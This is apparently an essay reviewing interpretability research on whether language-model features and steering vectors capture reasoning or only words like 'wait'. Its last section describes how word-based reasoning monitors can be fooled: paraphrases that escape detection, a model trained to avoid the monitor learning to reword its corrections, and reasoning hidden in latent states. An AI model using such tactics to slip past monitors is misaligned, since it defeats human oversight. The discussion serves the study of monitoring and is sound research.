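The term $a\,v_1$ is a cue that is the same every time, such as the word "wait". The term $b\,g$ is everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, spread randomly and evenly over $m$ other directions. Ma and colleagues prove that the expected squared length that survives from the varied part is at most

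$$b^2\,\frac{2\phi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{m}}{2b},$$

where $\phi$ is the height of the standard bell curve. This limit shrinks exponentially as $m$ grows.

For example, let $a = b = 1$, so that the cue and the varied content are equally large on average, and let $\lambda = 0.6$. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.7 and keeps 49% of its squared length, however many other directions there are. The exact average for the varied content depends strongly on that number:

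| | Varied content spread over 4 directions | Varied content spread over 100 directions |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | 49% kept | 49% kept |
| Varied content | 35% kept | 0.04% kept |

This happens even though the autoencoder has all the right directions. The hidden state contains the reasoning, but the autoencoder's entries do not include it.

The theorem is about stable and varied content, and Ma and colleagues apply it to words and reasoning by assuming that the stable part is a word and that the reasoning has no stable part of its own. If every deduction shared a direction, that direction could take the place of $v_1$, and the same argument would predict that the autoencoder keeps it. So the theorem shows how an autoencoder could keep a cue instead of the reasoning, but whether this happens depends on how models represent reasoning. Ma and colleagues describe the analysis as a motivation for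 the experiments.

The argument about the sparsity penalty also doesn't apply to the vectors of Venhoff and colleagues, who averaged hidden states without an autoencoder. An average can pick up a cue too, but not because of a sparsity penalty.

### How much the failed tests rule out

Reasoning may be too broad a category for any single feature to represent. Recalling a formula, noticing a contradiction and carrying a digit have little in common except that people describe them all as reasoning. The "6 plus 9" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is also active well outside arithmetic problems, comes closer to what Ma and colleagues are looking for. Searching for features of narrow operations may work better than searching for one feature of reasoning.

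Reasoning could also involve many features at once, or features that mix a cue with something deeper. Ma and colleagues say their results don't exclude either possibility. Some researchers have already changed the unit of analysis. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* analyzes whole steps because single-token features can miss when the reasoning changes direction. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* looks for directions without naming the behaviors first, because many are hard to define in words.

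A word can also be both a cue and a part of the reasoning. Once a model has written "Wait", a correction becomes likely. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple changes to the words a model writes improved its scores considerably, and they suggest that this doesn't engage its reasoning. That conclusion seems hasty, because if a model solves more problems after it writes "Wait", the word must have led to some useful computation. A feature that makes the model more likely to write "Wait" would then influence its reasoning through the text, even though the feature didn't detect the mistake.

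These tests are also limited because the models were reading finished text. Gemma can read someone else's solution without solving the problem, and a 64-token passage may contain only the preamble. The tests therefore show that the features don't reliably track reasoning in the text a model reads, but a feature could behave differently when the model reasons for itself.

Ma and colleagues amplified the three highest-ranked features in one layer of Gemma 3 12B and measured accuracy on AIME 2024 and on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The results don't settle whether those features represent reasoning or only reasoning words.

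| Feature | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| none | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The paper describes the changes as minimal or as reductions in accuracy. But an accuracy of 13.6% is well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so turning up the first feature did serious damage. This doesn't show that the feature was unrelated to reasoning, because turning up a component that matters for reasoning could also disrupt a model.

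The results also don't directly contradict Galichin and colleagues. Both groups used the same autoencoder for the R1 imitation, but Ma and colleagues chose features by a different score, so their candidates may not include the 46 that Galichin and colleagues selected. Applying the insertions and paraphrases to those 46 would be a more direct test.

### Identical words in different steps

*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (Jeong, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) compares identical words to test whether hidden states during reasoning reflect only the words. If they did, the same word should have much the same hidden state in every kind of step. GPT-5 labeled passages from three models' correct mathematical solutions with one of eight operations, including recall, deduction, arithmetic, and breaking a problem into parts. The team then trained probes to identify the operation from hidden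 states.

For each pair of operations, the comparison used words that were common in both, such as "the", "is", "so" and "that". In the early layers of Qwen3-8B, the states for these words were mixed together regardless of the operation. In the middle and later layers, they separated by operation, so "the" in a deduction had a different state from "the" in a step that breaks up the problem. In the last layer, the states partly mixed again.

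This rules out a probe that responds only to the current word, but the surrounding words could still influence the probe, since the "the" in a recalled formula may follow "the formula for". Jeong and colleagues therefore trained some classifiers on counts of the words in each passage and others on the passage's position in the solution. The table gives the probability that a classifier scores a random passage with a given operation above a random passage without it, averaged over operations. Guessing would give 0.5.

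| What the classifier used | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| position in the solution | 0.718 | 0.751 |
| words in the passage | 0.849 | 0.802 |
| hidden states | 0.937 | 0.899 |

The hidden states contain more information about the operation than a list of the words does, although the words alone predict it quite well. The probes also scored 0.919 in Qwen3-8B on passages with vocabulary typical of a different operation, so a few misleading words usually don't cause them to misclassify a passage.

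But GPT-5 assigned the labels by reading the text, so everything they record is in the text, and a better text classifier might match the probes. The labels are also imperfect, since GPT-5 agreed with the majority of human annotators on 64 of 84 passages. The study shows that models represent the kind of step a passage describes, beyond its use of words like "wait", but it isn't evidence that the representation carries out the step.

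Jeong and colleagues also tested the probes on solutions with wrong answers. The probes scored 0.955 on passages with factual errors and 0.971 on passages without them, so a state can clearly indicate "arithmetic" even when the arithmetic is wrong.

In another experiment, Jeong and colleagues prevented the first token of a step from attending to the 30 tokens before it, and the token's match with the step's operation fell. As a control, they did the same with kinds of discourse in a *Harry Potter* novel, such as questions and assertions, and saw no overall fall. The control is weak because the probes could barely detect those categories to begin with, scoring 0.551 averaged over layers, so the score had little room to fall. They didn't test whether changing the directions for the operations changes what a model does, so this is evidence about how a model represents the operations, not about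 whether it uses those representations.

### A backtracking direction that doesn't read as "wait"

A direction that changes the model's reasoning without matching any reasoning word would be better evidence. Ward, Lin and colleagues report one for backtracking in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025). They used the same R1 imitation as Galichin and colleagues, along with Llama 3.1 8B, the base model DeepSeek made it from.

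Ward and colleagues used GPT-4o to find the sentences in which the R1 imitation changed its approach. They took hidden states from 8 to 13 tokens before each of these sentences, usually near the start of the previous sentence, and subtracted an average over the reasoning in general. Vectors from this earlier window steered the model better than vectors from the backtracking itself. The earlier vectors are therefore less likely to have captured the word "wait" as it appeared, which is a risk with the vectors of Venhoff and colleagues.

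The base model also gave a usable vector when it read the same text. Adding this vector at layer 10 made the R1 imitation write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but the vector didn't point toward the unembedding rows for tokens containing "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers did, though they were less effective for steering.

As with the vectors that steered simple tasks, failing to read a vector from such an early layer (10 of 32) is weak evidence on its own. The base model's behavior is stronger evidence, because neither vector made it backtrack, even though the two models' vectors were quite similar (cosine 0.74). If the direction simply raised the score of "wait", it should have had some effect in both models. Ward and colleagues propose that the base model already represents something useful, perhaps more abstract than backtracking, and that training for reasoning taught the model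 to respond to it by changing course.

The weak point is that they measured success by counting "wait" and "hmm", so the evidence that the direction is about more than words depends on a count of words. They read a sample of the sentences found this way and judged about 83% to be real backtracking. Without steering, GPT-4o classified 63% of the sentences with "wait" as backtracking, and at the strongest setting 48%, so some of the extra "waits" may not have been real backtracking. Random noise also increased the number of "waits", though much less than the vector did.

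A clearer test would be to steer the model while preventing it from writing "wait", "hmm", "but" and similar words. If the model still abandoned its approach and tried another, the direction would have to affect more than the choice of those words.

Even then, the direction would be only part of the mechanism. Ward and colleagues found it active in many places where the model didn't backtrack, and sometimes inactive where it did. They studied only one reasoning model and suspect that several such signals combine.

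Their results seem to conflict with those of Galichin and colleagues, who found none of their 46 features in an autoencoder trained on the base model. But a base model's states can contain a direction that its autoencoder hasn't learned as a feature, especially if the autoencoder was trained on little reasoning text. The two results also come from different layers. Perhaps the base model already has a signal at layer 10, and further training adds features around layer 19 that turn the signal into words, but nobody has traced such a connection.

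### What a monitor would miss

A developer might want to use reasoning features to monitor a model, for example to detect when it is planning or reconsidering something. If the features mostly follow style, the monitor will produce both false positives and false negatives. It would flag the directions for hikers and the advice on packing plates but miss the impersonal account of the sticker problem, even though the subtraction is the same.

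Ward and colleagues compared a search for the word "wait" with GPT-4o's labels, which gives a rough idea of how well a monitor would do if it had learned only that word. In the unsteered reasoning, the search found 65% of the sentences that GPT-4o labeled as backtracking. More than a third of the sentences it flagged were false positives by GPT-4o's labels, or about one in six by the researchers' own reading.

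Rewording can also defeat this kind of monitor. For about three quarters of the features that Ma and colleagues report, Gemini needed no more than two rounds to produce both the false alarms and the paraphrases that escaped detection. Gemini was searching for these failures and could check its attempts against the feature, so a model wouldn't necessarily produce them by accident. But if developers trained a model to avoid triggering the monitor, it could learn to write "This gives 12, which is too large" instead of "Wait, that's wrong" and still correct itself.

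Some models do their intermediate reasoning in hidden states, without writing it out. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tracked which multiple-choice answer such a model favored at each internal step. In 32% of cases, the model favored one answer for at least three steps, then switched to another and kept it as its final answer. In 72% of these reversals, the abandoned answer was the wrong option most similar in meaning to the question, so the switches were probably not random. A monitor that had learned only the vocabulary of backtracking would have no words to detect during these reversals.
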